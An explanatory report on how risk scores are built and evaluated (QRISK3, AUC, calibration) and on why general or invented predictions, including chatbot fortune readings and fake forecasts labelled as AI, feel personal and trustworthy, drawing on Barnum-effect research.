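# Why AI risk scores feel personal and trustworthy, and whether the trust is warranted

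## What a risk score says and what it means to trust one

A risk score is a number, grade or category that indicates how likely an event is for a person. It is computed from data about that person and other people. The event may be a heart attack in the next ten years, the return of a cancer after surgery, a loan default or a student's failure to graduate. Doctors use risk scores to decide who should take a cholesterol-lowering drug or go to intensive care, and lenders use them to set loan terms. Patients and customers often see the scores too, on a clinic's screen or in a phone app.

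Older scores mostly came from regression, a statistical method that gives each piece of information a weight. Newer ones often come from machine learning, which can pick up more complex patterns. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) treats both as predictive AI. The difference matters less to someone reading a score than one might expect, because both kinds of model learn from past cases with recorded outcomes.

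### From old records to a new number

One example is QRISK3, a calculator that UK guidelines recommend for estimating the chance of a heart attack or stroke. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes how its makers built it from the general practice records of 7.89 million patients in England. At the start, the patients were aged 25 to 84, had no cardiovascular disease and did not take statins (the usual cholesterol-lowering drugs). The researchers noted what each record held at that point, then searched later practice, hospital and death records for heart disease, strokes from a blocked vessel and "mini-strokes". By the end of the follow-up, 363,565 patients had developed at least one of these conditions.

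Once they had the outcomes, the researchers fitted a model, which means a computer searched for the weights that best accounted for who fell ill and when. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method in which each risk factor multiplies the rate at which events occur, and fitted it separately for women and men.

To calculate a new person's risk, let *S* be the share of people with reference values who stay free of the disease for ten years, and let *m* be the product of the new person's multipliers. The ten-year risk is 1 − *S*^*m*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 0.98, the person's age triples the event rate, smoking multiplies it by 1.5 and blood pressure multiplies it by 1.4. Then *m* is 3 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 6.3, 0.98^6.3 is about 0.88, and the risk is about 12%. The real equations have many more terms, and some of the multipliers change with age, but the steps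 are the same.

The last step is often to convert the number into a grade. Under the guidance in force when QRISK3 appeared, a ten-year risk of 10% or more counted as high, so a person at 12% and a person at 40% were both "high risk". Grades are easier to understand than percentages, but they contain less information.

A model can fit the people it was built from and fail on everyone else, so Hippisley-Cox and her co-authors kept back 328 practices, with 2.67 million patients, and tested the finished equations on them. External validation is a stricter test, which Van Calster and colleagues define as testing a model on people from a different place, period or setting. QRISK3's successor, QR4, was validated this way. In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024) fitted it to patients in England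 and tested it on patients there and in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

### What "12%" means

Suppose a 58-year-old woman types her details into a heart risk calculator and reads, "Your ten-year risk is 12%." This means that about 12 of every 100 people with the same recorded values will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. According to the QRISK website, its calculator presents "the average risk of people with the same risk factors".

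*Risk Predictions*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, compares risk to a dial with a red sector and a needle. The score estimates the size of the red sector before the needle spins. The woman will then either have the event or not, but her result alone can't show whether 12% was right, so checking it requires results from a group of people.

The "same recorded values" include only what the QRISK form asks about. It asks about smoking, migraine, steroid tablets and postcode, among other things, but not diet or exercise. Two women who match on every field get the same 12%, even if one runs marathons and the other hardly walks. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define an individual's estimated risk this way, as the probability of the event among people with the same values. Everyone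 belongs to many such groups, so a different choice of questions could give the same woman a different number. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

### Ranking people and getting the numbers right

A risk score can be good or bad in two separate ways, and the standard terms for them are discrimination and calibration (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). Discrimination is how well a model gives higher risks to people who have the event than to people who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies. For example, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event.

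The difference is easier to see in a made-up example where three models each score the same ten people, four of whom go on to have the event.

| Person | Model A | Model B | Model C | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 10% | 40% | no |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | 40% | no |
| Chloe | 20% | 10% | 40% | no |
| Dev | 20% | 10% | 40% | yes |
| Ellen | 20% | 10% | 40% | no |
| Farid | 60% | 30% | 40% | yes |
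| Grace | 60% | 30% | 40% | no |
| Hugo | 60% | 30% | 40% | yes |
| Ines | 60% | 30% | 40% | yes |
| Jonas | 60% | 30% | 40% | no |

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of events that a model catches against its share of false alarms, at every possible cut-off. A simpler way to get the same number is to pair each person who had the event with each person who did not, and check whether the model gave the higher risk to the person who had the event. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* scores each pair 1 for a correct ranking, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a wrong one, and the AUC is the average of these scores.

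Four people with the event and six without make 24 pairs. Model A ranks 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong (Dev, who had the event, scored below Grace and Jonas, who did not). Counting each tie as half a point, that gives 17 points out of 24, an AUC of 0.71. A perfect ranking would give 1, and tossing a coin would give 0.5 on average. Model A is also perfectly calibrated in this sample, since one in five of the people at 20% had the event, as did three in five of those at 60%. Ten people are far too few for a real check, though. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without.

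Model B gives each person half the risk that Model A does. The order of the people stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.71, and by that measure alone the two models are equally good. But Model B's predictions add up to two events, when four occur. Ana to Ellen are each given a 10% risk, although the event occurs in 20% of their group.

Real models show the same gap. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two heart-risk models, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

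A good ranking may be enough for a doctor who only wants to know whom to see first, but a patient reading her own score also needs the model to be well calibrated, because calibration gives "12%" its meaning. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation. A model that badly overstates their chance of a live birth gives them false hope, however well it ranks couples.

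Model C gives everyone a 40% risk. Four in ten people had the event, so the average prediction matches the average outcome, and the model is perfectly calibrated on average. But it can't separate people at higher risk from people at lower risk. All 24 pairs are ties, which makes 12 points out of 24 and an AUC of 0.5. The UCSF chapter describes a similar fictional laboratory, AgnoSIA, which tells all 300 of its cancer patients that their risk of recurrence is 20%. The cancer comes back in 61 of them, so the laboratory's figure is almost exactly right on average, but it is useless for deciding who needs chemotherapy.

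Model C is troublesome because its customers could not tell that their answers made no difference. Ana might answer thirty questions, wait for a progress bar and read "40%". She would have no way to discover the problem unless she compared scores with Jonas.

### The score and the reader's view of it

Ana's case shows why it helps to separate facts about a score from people's impressions of it. Actual personalisation is the degree to which an output depends on the recipient's own data. Model C has none. QRISK3 has a good deal, though less when users leave cholesterol and blood pressure blank, as its web form allows. Perceived personalisation is the degree to which the recipient feels that an output was made for them or describes them. The thirty questions might give Ana a strong sense of this, while she might see a percentage from a well-tested model as a statistic about other people.

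Barreñada and colleagues go further and would not call any risk estimate "personalised". They argue that health AI will always give estimates for groups, however narrow, and that only the decision a doctor and patient reach together can be personal. This is a stricter use of the word than the one here, where actual personalisation comes in degrees and a score for a narrow group can have a lot of it.

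Accuracy can likewise be measured or perceived. Measured accuracy is how well predictions match recorded outcomes in a test, and AUC and calibration are two ways of reporting it. Perceived accuracy is how correct a user judges the output or the system to be. A patient can hardly test a ten-year forecast before she has to act on it, and her own outcome would be little evidence of its accuracy anyway. So unless someone shows her the test results, her sense that the score is accurate has to be based on something other than measured accuracy.

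Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. In this report, trust means a user's stated belief that a system or its output is dependable, and reliance means acting on the output. A man may say he trusts his 12% risk score but never fill his statin prescription, while another may doubt his score and take statins anyway to be safe.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured both reported trust and reliance in the same people. Their 298 participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 cases. They then filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Their trust scores correlated only weakly with how often they had agreed with the advice (*r* = 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less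 trust than the others but did not rely on the advice any less.

The stakes in that experiment were imaginary, and agreement is a rough measure of reliance because people can reach the same answer as a machine on their own. Even so, a correlation that low is a good reason not to assume that people who call a system trustworthy in a survey would follow its advice.

### When trust is warranted

Warranted trust is trust that matches the system's measured accuracy for the use in question. People can go wrong by believing a worthless score or by dismissing a sound one. The use matters because a score can be accurate for only some people. According to the QRISK website, its calculator is valid only for people who have no diagnosis of heart disease or stroke and are not on statins. A man who has already had a heart attack therefore has no good reason to trust his QRISK score, however well the model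 performed on the people it was meant for.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that trust in a system is warranted only if the system's real ability to do its job causes that trust. In their example, a user trusts a model because its interface looks good. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the model will often be good too. But if somebody quietly broke the model and left the interface unchanged, the user would trust it just as much, so Jacovi and colleagues would call the trust unwarranted even while the model worked.

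Their idea leads to a test in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. If trust does not change, it did not come from the system's performance. The source of trust matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether users could tell a good score from a bad one, though it may seem unimportant for a single patient who happens to trust a good score, since her outcome is the same either way.

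Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust also requires the user to have something to lose, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. Many experiments would not meet this condition. It is probably too strict for stated belief, which people can report about almost anything, but it is a fair warning against assuming that people would still hold the beliefs they report in a laboratory when facing a real diagnosis.

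Users mostly see only the output. A model fitted to millions of records can report "12%" or "high risk", and so can a commercial app that has never published a test. A chatbot can write the same words, or give someone's heart a letter grade, without using a model fitted to predict that event. On a phone, the three may look alike. Why a score feels personal and dependable to the person who receives it is therefore a separate question from whether testing supports that feeling.

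## Why a general statement can feel personal

People often feel that a text describes them specifically when it would describe almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and most of the evidence for it comes from fake personality tests. A reader can immediately compare a personality sketch with what she knows about herself, but she can't check a ten-year risk forecast for years. If people misjudge how well the sketches describe them, they probably judge risk scores no better.

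### Thirty-nine copies of one sketch

In the late 1940s, a nightclub graphologist, who claimed to read character from handwriting, told the Los Angeles psychologist Bertram Forer that his work was scientific because his clients agreed with his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get just as much agreement by giving readings blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) recounts this exchange and then describes a classroom experiment in which Forer did roughly what he had described.

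Forer's introductory psychology students had heard about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire on hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes, and asked to take it. Thirty-nine filled it in. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All 39 sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. The class had a quiz that day, so Forer could seat the students two places apart without making anyone suspicious.

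The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch described their own basic characteristics. The ratings Forer published average 4.31 for the test and 4.26 for the sketch. Only five students gave the sketch less than 4. When he asked who thought the test had done a good job, nearly all the students raised their hands. He then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. They all raised their hands and burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies to try on their friends.

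The students had also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and these marks vary more than the overall ratings do. Seven of the 13 statements, in shortened form, give an idea of the range:

| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to be critical of yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You sometimes doubt your decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You seem controlled but are insecure inside | 35 | 3 | 1 |
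| You are sociable at times and reserved at others | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| You have a lot of unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| You have had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

On average, the students accepted about ten of the 13 statements. Only two accepted them all, but 16 gave the sketch the top rating. So at least 14 students noticed that part of the sketch did not fit them, but gave this little weight when they rated it.

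The students' opinion of the test depended even less on the evidence. Those who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but Forer found no such relationship for ratings of the test. The most critical student accepted five statements, gave the sketch a 2 and still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that once a sketch reaches some minimum of agreement, people accept all of it and extend their approval to the test. With only 39 students, and nearly all the ratings at 4 or 5, he could easily have missed a real relationship, but that one student's ratings are hard to explain any other way.

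Forer used the term "personal validation" for checking a test by asking clients whether its results are right. He thought the method was useless when the results would fit everybody. Nearly everyone is self-critical, though to different degrees, and the sketch doesn't specify the degree. A reader knows her own doubts well and other people's hardly at all, so the statement seems specific to her. Her answer, "yes, that's me", is honest and correct, but it isn't evidence for the test, because other readers would say the same. Forer argued that supporting a test requires a variety of predictions that differ from client to client and turn out to be correct.

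Forer taught the class and had designed the test himself, and the students had asked to take it. No second group received a real profile or a sketch that he admitted was generic. The students were clearly convinced, but we can't tell from the results which part of the setup convinced them.

Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Eight remembered a lower rating for the sketch than they had given, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought they had misremembered to protect their self-esteem, but they may simply have wanted to look less gullible. Either way, people who have learned of a trick seem to understate how much they believed it, which is a reason to be careful with later claims to have seen through a fake.

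### How Barnum got into it

Paul Meehl, a psychologist in Minnesota, introduced the name a few years later in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956). He took it from a colleague, Donald Paterson, who used to speak of "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum". Barnum was a circus owner whose formula for success was to have a little something for everybody.

Meehl was complaining more about psychologists than about their clients. Psychologists' reports would say that a psychiatric patient had some trouble relating emotionally to others, or might have problems with sexuality. This is true of so many psychiatric patients that the psychologist could have written it without giving a test. Meehl used "Barnum effect" for procedures that seem to succeed because their descriptions are trivial. Later writers used the term for how readers respond to such descriptions. *The 'Barnum Effect'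 in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of more than three decades of experiments, defines it as people's tendency to accept vague and general statements as descriptions of their unique personalities.

Meehl's definition also includes a warning that trivial statements can hide others that are not trivial and may be wrong. A wellness app might tell a man that he sometimes sleeps badly, that he could exercise more, that stress affects how he feels, and that his heart is ageing unusually fast. He knows that the first three are true. He can't check the fourth, which is the only one that could send him to a doctor, but he may believe it because he has already agreed with the other three.

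### A statement that fits nine people in ten

Meehl's point depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has some characteristic. Suppose a statement fits 900 people out of 1,000. A fortune-teller who says it to all 1,000 will be right 900 times. But because she says the same thing to the other 100, her customers learn nothing about which group they belong to. Like Model C in the previous section, which gave everyone a 40% risk, she has an AUC of 0.5.

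Suppose, by comparison, that a genuine test correctly identifies 85% of the people the statement fits and 85% of those it doesn't.

| | Fortune-teller | Genuine test |
|---|---|---|
| Right about people the statement fits | 900 of 900 | 765 of 900 |
| Right about people it does not fit | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Right in total | 900 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.85 |

The test makes 50 more mistakes than the fortune-teller, who says "yes" to everyone. It correctly tells 85 people that the statement doesn't fit them, but it wrongly tells 135 others the same thing. In general, let *P* be the share of people whom the statement fits, *s* the share of the others whom the test recognises, and *m* the share of fitting people whom it misses. The test makes fewer errors than saying "yes" to everyone only if (1 − *P*) × *s* is greater than *P* × *m*. Equivalently, *P* must be below *s*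 / (*s* + *m*), which is one of the inequalities that Meehl gives. Here the limit is 0.85, and *P* is 0.9.

Meehl's own example is the reverse of this one. In a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic, a test sign detects 85% of the psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. A psychologist who relies on it will misclassify more patients than one who skips the test and calls nobody psychotic.

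Even so, only the genuine test distinguishes people the statement fits from people it doesn't. Of the 220 people it classifies as exceptions, 85 (39%) really are, compared with 10% of the whole population. The test is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to know whether she is an exception, although the fortune-teller is better for anyone who judges a service by how often its customers agree with what they're told, or who wants to sell such a service.

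The fortune-teller seems even more accurate when she makes several statements. If she uses 13 statements that each fit 90% of people, the average reader will find 11.7 of them correct. If the statements are also independent of one another, about 97% of readers will find at least ten correct. Forer's students found about ten correct on average, although his statements were often less universal than these.

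Dickson and Kelly object to the assumption, common in this literature, that people accept these sketches because they are gullible or don't know themselves. Many of the statements are true, and people have nothing else to compare them with. Few people would accept an obviously false statement, such as that they had one brown eye and one grey. On this view, the reader's mistake is to treat a true statement as proof that the test is good.

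### Which parts of the trick matter

A personality sketch like Forer's may appeal to readers for reasons other than its accuracy. It has the reader's name on it, it is mostly flattering, it comes from an expert, and some of its statements cover both a trait and its opposite. Researchers can separate these influences by giving everyone the same text and changing one thing about how it is presented. Dickson and Kelly collected the results of such studies.

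People tend to rate a personality description as more accurate when they are told it was written for them, even if it wasn't. In 1972 Snyder and Larson told one group that their personality interpretation was specifically for them, and told another that theirs was generally true of people. The first group rated theirs as a more accurate description of themselves. Several later experiments found the same effect, though one found only a trend in that direction and another found no significant effect.

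It is less clear whether people also think the text fits only them. In several studies, people rated their description as truer of themselves than of people in general. In 1977, Greene asked students more directly. They agreed that the description was accurate, but not that it described them as a unique person, and they saw that it would suit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene later compared a Barnum sketch with a real profile from a personality inventory and a false one made by reversing the person's scores. Students rated the Barnum sketch as the most accurate but also the least specific to them.

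Dickson and Kelly suggest that people make this distinction when asked directly, but may not otherwise. If so, anyone who receives an impressive description could ask whether it would also fit other people. Harris and Greene's result is a problem for real tests, however. Students thought the real profile was less accurate even though it contained more information about them, presumably because a specific statement has more chances to be wrong.

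There is also good evidence that flattery makes people more willing to accept a description. In a 1955 study by Sundberg, the most accepted interpretations had five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, and the least accepted had two. Later researchers wrote favourable and unfavourable versions in advance, and people accepted the favourable ones more readily. Dickson and Kelly report one exception, a study that had judges read people's comments instead of asking people for ratings. When other researchers repeated it with ratings, people preferred the favourable sketches.

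People may prefer flattering statements partly because unflattering ones are often true of fewer people. For example, "you are well liked" is kinder than "you are disliked", but it also fits more readers. Forer's results are compatible with a preference for either flattery or accuracy. His students were least willing to accept that their aspirations were unrealistic, yet 35 of the 39 accepted the unflattering statement that they were insecure inside.

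An authoritative source matters less than one might guess. In one comparison, 57 people who got their sketch from a psychologist gave it an average of 4.38, and 79 who got it from an inexperienced student gave it 4.05, which was not a significant difference. In another, sketches from a graduate student and from a clinical psychologist both averaged 4.6. Computer printouts were rated no higher than handwritten sketches. Even a satirical test led to similar ratings, with an average of 3.84 from the 13 people who took it and 4.06 from 16 who believed that their sketch came from a valid test. These groups are too small to rule out a modest effect, though. For one experiment, Dickson and Kelly give averages of 3.48 for a computer, 3.48 for a psychologist and 2.37 for a fellow student, and report no significant difference. With 29 people in each group that is surprising, and the last figure may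 be a misprint.

Unfavourable descriptions are an exception. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people accept them more readily from someone of high status. This exception may matter more than the rule for health scores, since "high risk" is unfavourable. One experiment tested whether a computer's prestige would also make people more likely to accept unfavourable feedback, and found no evidence that it did.

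Of the features that may make a general statement feel personal, two-sided wording has the least direct support. "You are sociable at times and reserved at others" covers nearly every reader, and 34 of Forer's students accepted it. Sundberg listed such double-headed statements as one of the standard types. They may also work because readers fill in a vague statement with their own memories, so two people agree with the same words for different reasons. Both explanations are plausible, but Dickson and Kelly report no experiment that changed only the two-sided wording.

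People have some ability to recognise themselves in a description, but it seems to be weak in those without training. Clinical psychology students found a sketch based on a real inventory more informative than a Barnum sketch, while first-year students could not tell which was more informative. Greene and his co-workers asked students to choose between their actual profile and its opposite. Senior and graduate students chose correctly with reliability. Second-year students did not in the first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but they did in a second.

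Reading a description can also change how people see themselves. In a 1974 experiment, people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance, then answered questions about their own personality. Those with the "high" profile rated themselves as more dominant. It is unknown whether they behaved any differently. But if they had been asked whether the profile sounded like them, some of their agreement would have been a result of reading it.

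### An online repeat with 2,269 students

Forer's demonstration still works on people who grew up with the internet. Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin, of Nantes Université in France, built an online version as a teaching exercise and reported the results in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024). Over five yearly cohorts, 2,269 psychology students took the fake test before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would be willing to use it as psychologists.

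According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, the teachers told students that the test was validated and state of the art. It had 30 typical personality-test statements, such as "I tend to procrastinate", followed by 20 "life dreams" that included living forever and winning the lottery. The average rating was 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The comparable figure is the 4.31 that Forer's students gave his test, since both groups were rating the instrument. The newer students were noticeably less impressed, perhaps because of scepticism, the lack of a teacher in the room, or those life dreams, but we can't tell which from the numbers. Most were still impressed, and 77% would have used the test on patients, a stronger endorsement than Forer had asked for. Gonthier and Thomassin wanted to know whether being fooled made students more interested in measurement,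 and found that the experience was associated with more interest and enthusiasm and with higher grades. They did not try to separate the effects of label, flattery and source.

### When a tailored message looks generic

In all these experiments, readers took generic text for personal. People also make the opposite mistake and take personalized text for generic. The best examples come from advertising research. Marketers pay to insert names, past purchases and other personal details into messages, so they want to know whether anybody notices.

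Three experiments at the University of Miami found that adding a personal detail to a message often doesn't make it more appealing. The internet psychologist Graham Jones (2015) describes them in *Web Personalisation is more complicated than you thought*. In one, the message addressed some people by their real name and others as "Dear Consumer", and both groups were equally interested in the product. Using the wrong name put people off. In another, the researchers already knew where participants liked to go on holiday. They showed everyone an advertisement for that kind of place, but named the favourite destination only for some. Naming it made no difference. Showing the right kind of holiday was apparently enough to make the advertisement seem relevant.

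The experiments also showed that recipients sometimes mistook tailored messages for generic ones, and vice versa. They responded better when they believed a message was meant for them, whether or not it was. Counting the personal details in a message therefore doesn't measure how personal it seems to a company's customers.

*Examining the (In)effectiveness of Personalized Communication* reports an experiment in which 289 people received either a generic digital newsletter or one of four personalised versions. The personalised versions were no more persuasive. *It Is All in the Name* (2016) compared three ways of personalising an advertisement: using the reader's name, saying that the message is for that reader, and including details of the reader's life. These methods affected attention and attitude through how personal the advertisement seemed to the reader. Greater attention led to more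 negative thoughts as well as more positive ones, so it did not always help the advertiser.

The direction of cause and effect is uncertain here. Researchers can randomly assign who gets a tailored message, but they can't assign who feels that a message is personal. They have to ask about that feeling afterwards, and people who already like an advertisement may be more willing to say it was made for them.

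Health researchers address part of this problem with a design called placebo tailoring. Everyone receives the same advice, and only the signs of tailoring vary, so any difference between the groups must come from the appearance of personalisation. *The effect of placebo tailoring on smoking cessation* (Webb Hooper, Rodríguez De Ybarra and Baker, 2013) reports a randomised trial of this design with smokers. Quitting is a much more demanding test than a favourable opinion of the advice, since a smoker can find a leaflet strikingly personal and still keep smoking.

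### Fortune-telling with chatbots

Forer took most of his sketch from astrology, and people now get astrological readings from chatbots. In China, many people ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, to tell their fortune. They enter their date and time of birth, tell the model to act as a master of a traditional fortune-telling system, and ask about love, work or exams. They often post the answer online.

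Unlike Forer's sketch, these readings can be substantially personalised. Someone born in March may well get a different text from someone born in June. But a birth date does not help the model predict who will pass an exam, so using it makes the reading no more accurate. Users can easily forget this when a form asks for the exact hour of their birth. If they also type in that they are changing jobs or have quarrelled with a partner, the model can easily mention these details, and they will feel that the reading shows knowledge of them.

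In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 232 posts and 23,340 comments on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Among commenters who took a clear position, more believed the readings than disbelieved them. People often called a reading accurate because it matched their life story or because a later event seemed to confirm it. Li and colleagues interpret this as the Barnum effect together with confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief and overlook what contradicts it.

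Some users tried to check a prediction by asking the same question again or putting it to a second model. These checks are better than none, since a prediction that changes with every attempt can't be worth much. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models may give the same answer only because they learned from the same astrology texts.

For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 regular users and followed online communities for three weeks, collecting 1,842 posts. They found that some users changed a question slightly and asked again until they got a satisfactory answer, which they then discussed with others. If each answer independently had a one in three chance of being what the user hoped for, the chance of getting at least one such answer in five attempts would be 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. If she shared only that answer,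 her friends would see only a chatbot response that matched what she already felt.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, classified 1,045 posts from two platforms and found 61% positive, 17% neutral and 6% negative. Positive posts often praised the accuracy of predictions, though some only joked that chatbots would put fortune-tellers out of work. The 61% measures the tone of the posts, not the share of users who were satisfied or of predictions that came true. For the larger platform, the researchers collected the top 200 search results for each set of keywords, and posts in the whole sample averaged 620 likes. A post saying that nothing happened would probably not have ranked high enough to be included.

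Selective posting can make a chatbot look more accurate than it is. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they will pass an exam that half of all candidates pass, and its answers are no better than a coin toss. It will be right for about 500 of them. If 20% of the people with a correct prediction post about it, and 5% of those with a wrong one, there will be about 100 posts about correct predictions and 25 about wrong ones. Judging by the posts, the chatbot would appear to be right 80% of the time, although every post is truthful and the real figure is 50%. To find the real figure, someone would need a list of all 1,000 questions and the first answer to each, made before the exam results came out.

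Here too, people can believe a reading without relying on it. The 20 users whom Lin and colleagues interviewed went to the chatbot more for comfort than for forecasts. Its answers rarely changed what they already believed or had decided, though some reported small changes in behaviour. Ling and colleagues likewise found that people facing a major decision were cautious and treated a reading as one extra opinion. Part of this may reflect how people like to describe themselves to a researcher, but the findings do suggest that many of those who post "so accurate!" under a horoscope would not base a career decision on it.

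## Belief in invented predictions labelled as AI

Many people who ask a chatbot to tell their fortune were already open to the idea, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how other people react to an AI system's predictions about them. A better test is to give an invented prediction to people who didn't seek one. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) did this with 238 adults in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*. They presented much the same forecast as the work of AI, astrology and personality psychology, and asked how believable each version was.

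### An investment game with a fixed ending

The participants first entered the date, hour and place of their birth and took a short personality test adapted from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. Then they played an investment game, dividing 10,000 virtual dollars among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds, each representing a year. Markets could be good or bad, and players saw a forecast before each round. The researchers promised more pay for better results. Players also answered questions about their attitude to risk and received a "customized" portfolio recommendation, which was the same for everybody.

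The researchers told participants that they would get personalised predictions about their future investing, based on their answers and how they played the game. In fact, the predictions were fixed. Each person read three of them in random order, one from each supposed source. A typical AI version began, "Within the digital echo of your actions, AI sifts through the noise", and went on to mention the reader's "clicks, likes, and digital whispers", although the game had apparently involved no likes.

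After these openings, the three predictions had the same content. In the sample texts, the sentences that follow "Based on our AI model analysis" match those that follow "Based on your astrological sign" word for word. A randomly chosen half of the participants read that they were rational investors whose portfolios would do better than average, while the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse.

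Participants then rated each prediction on eight statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements made up each scale.

| Scale | Statements |
|---|---|
| Perceived validity | "I find the prediction convincing"; "The prediction is accurate" |
| Perceived personalisation | "I can identify with the prediction"; "The prediction describes me very well" |
| Perceived reliability | "The source of the prediction is reliable"; "I trust the source of the prediction" |
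| Perceived usefulness | "I find the prediction helpful"; "The prediction is useful for making future decisions" |

The validity scale roughly measures perceived accuracy, and the reliability scale measures trust. The personalisation scale measures whether the reader thinks the prediction describes her, but not whether she thinks it was made for her, so it covers only half of perceived personalisation.

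### Flattery and the midpoint

Lee and colleagues report that people generally found the invented predictions convincing, with a baseline validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. That baseline is a statistical model's estimate for a woman with a bachelor's degree, average on the other measures, who has just read a flattering prediction attributed to AI. The other results are differences from that baseline.

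The same woman would rate personalisation at 5.33, 0.23 points above validity. She would rate usefulness at 4.47, 0.63 below validity, and reliability at 4.19, 0.91 below validity and barely above the midpoint of 4. So she would agree that the prediction described her but would be close to neutral about its source. Personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower on validity and almost a full point lower on reliability.

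People who read the unflattering prediction rated its validity 1.19 points lower, which puts the estimate for the same woman at 3.91, just below the midpoint. The headline finding therefore holds for the half of the sample that read the flattering prediction, while the other half was on average undecided. Averaging the two groups gives an estimate of about 4.5, a much weaker endorsement than 5.10. An average near the midpoint may also combine the ratings of some people who believed the prediction and others who rejected it.

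The effect of flattery was nearly twice as large as the difference between AI and astrology. In a master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) found that flattering predictions scored higher on all four scales. The thesis uses data from the same 238 participants, so it is a second analysis and not a replication.

As with the Barnum sketches, vanity is only one possible explanation. The participants had just invested for ten rounds, so anyone who had played cautiously had a good reason to reject "impulsive". This makes it hard to say how patients would respond to a health score. "High risk" is just as unwelcome as "impulsive", but patients have not observed their own arteries in the way the participants had observed their own investing.

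### Is it superstition?

Lee and colleagues interpret their results as "rational superstition", the philosopher Alexander Wilson's phrase for a quasi-superstitious faith in technology. On this view, people believe AI predictions for much the same reasons that they believe horoscopes. In support of this, people who rated the astrological prediction highly also tended to rate the AI prediction highly, and belief was related to some personal characteristics that have little to do with evidence.

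The published figures for these characteristics are hard to compare because the questionnaires have different ranges. Multiplying each figure by the standard deviation of that questionnaire's scores in the sample gives the approximate difference in rated validity between an average scorer and someone one standard deviation above average, who scores higher than about five people in six.

| Characteristic | Change in rated validity (7-point scale) | Statistically significant? |
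|---|---|---|
| Paranormal belief | +0.4 | yes |
| Positive attitude to AI | +0.3 | yes |
| Interest in one's future investing | +0.3 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | −0.2 | yes |
| Analytic thinking | +0.2 | no |

All of these are smaller than the effect of flattery. The result for analytic thinking surprised the researchers, who had expected analytic people to trust AI more and astrology less. The estimate for AI was in the expected direction and about as large as the one for conscientiousness, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking style may therefore still make a difference, but it seems clear that analytic participants were not noticeably harder to fool. Familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology had no detectable effect either.

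The similarity between the AI and astrology ratings is weak evidence of superstition. Each participant read essentially the same forecast three times within a few minutes, and her opinion of herself presumably didn't change in that time. If she already thinks she keeps her emotions out of money matters, she should agree with a prediction that says so, whatever its source.

Participants also had a good reason to believe the predictions, because researchers had told them that the predictions used the data they had just supplied: their hour of birth, answers to personality questions and ten rounds of investment decisions. A model could plausibly learn something about how a person invests from those decisions. Believing the predictions was like trusting a false label on a medicine bottle, which is a sign of being misinformed rather than superstitious. Participants also rated the same content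 lower when it was attributed to astrology, as we would expect if they were using the source as evidence.

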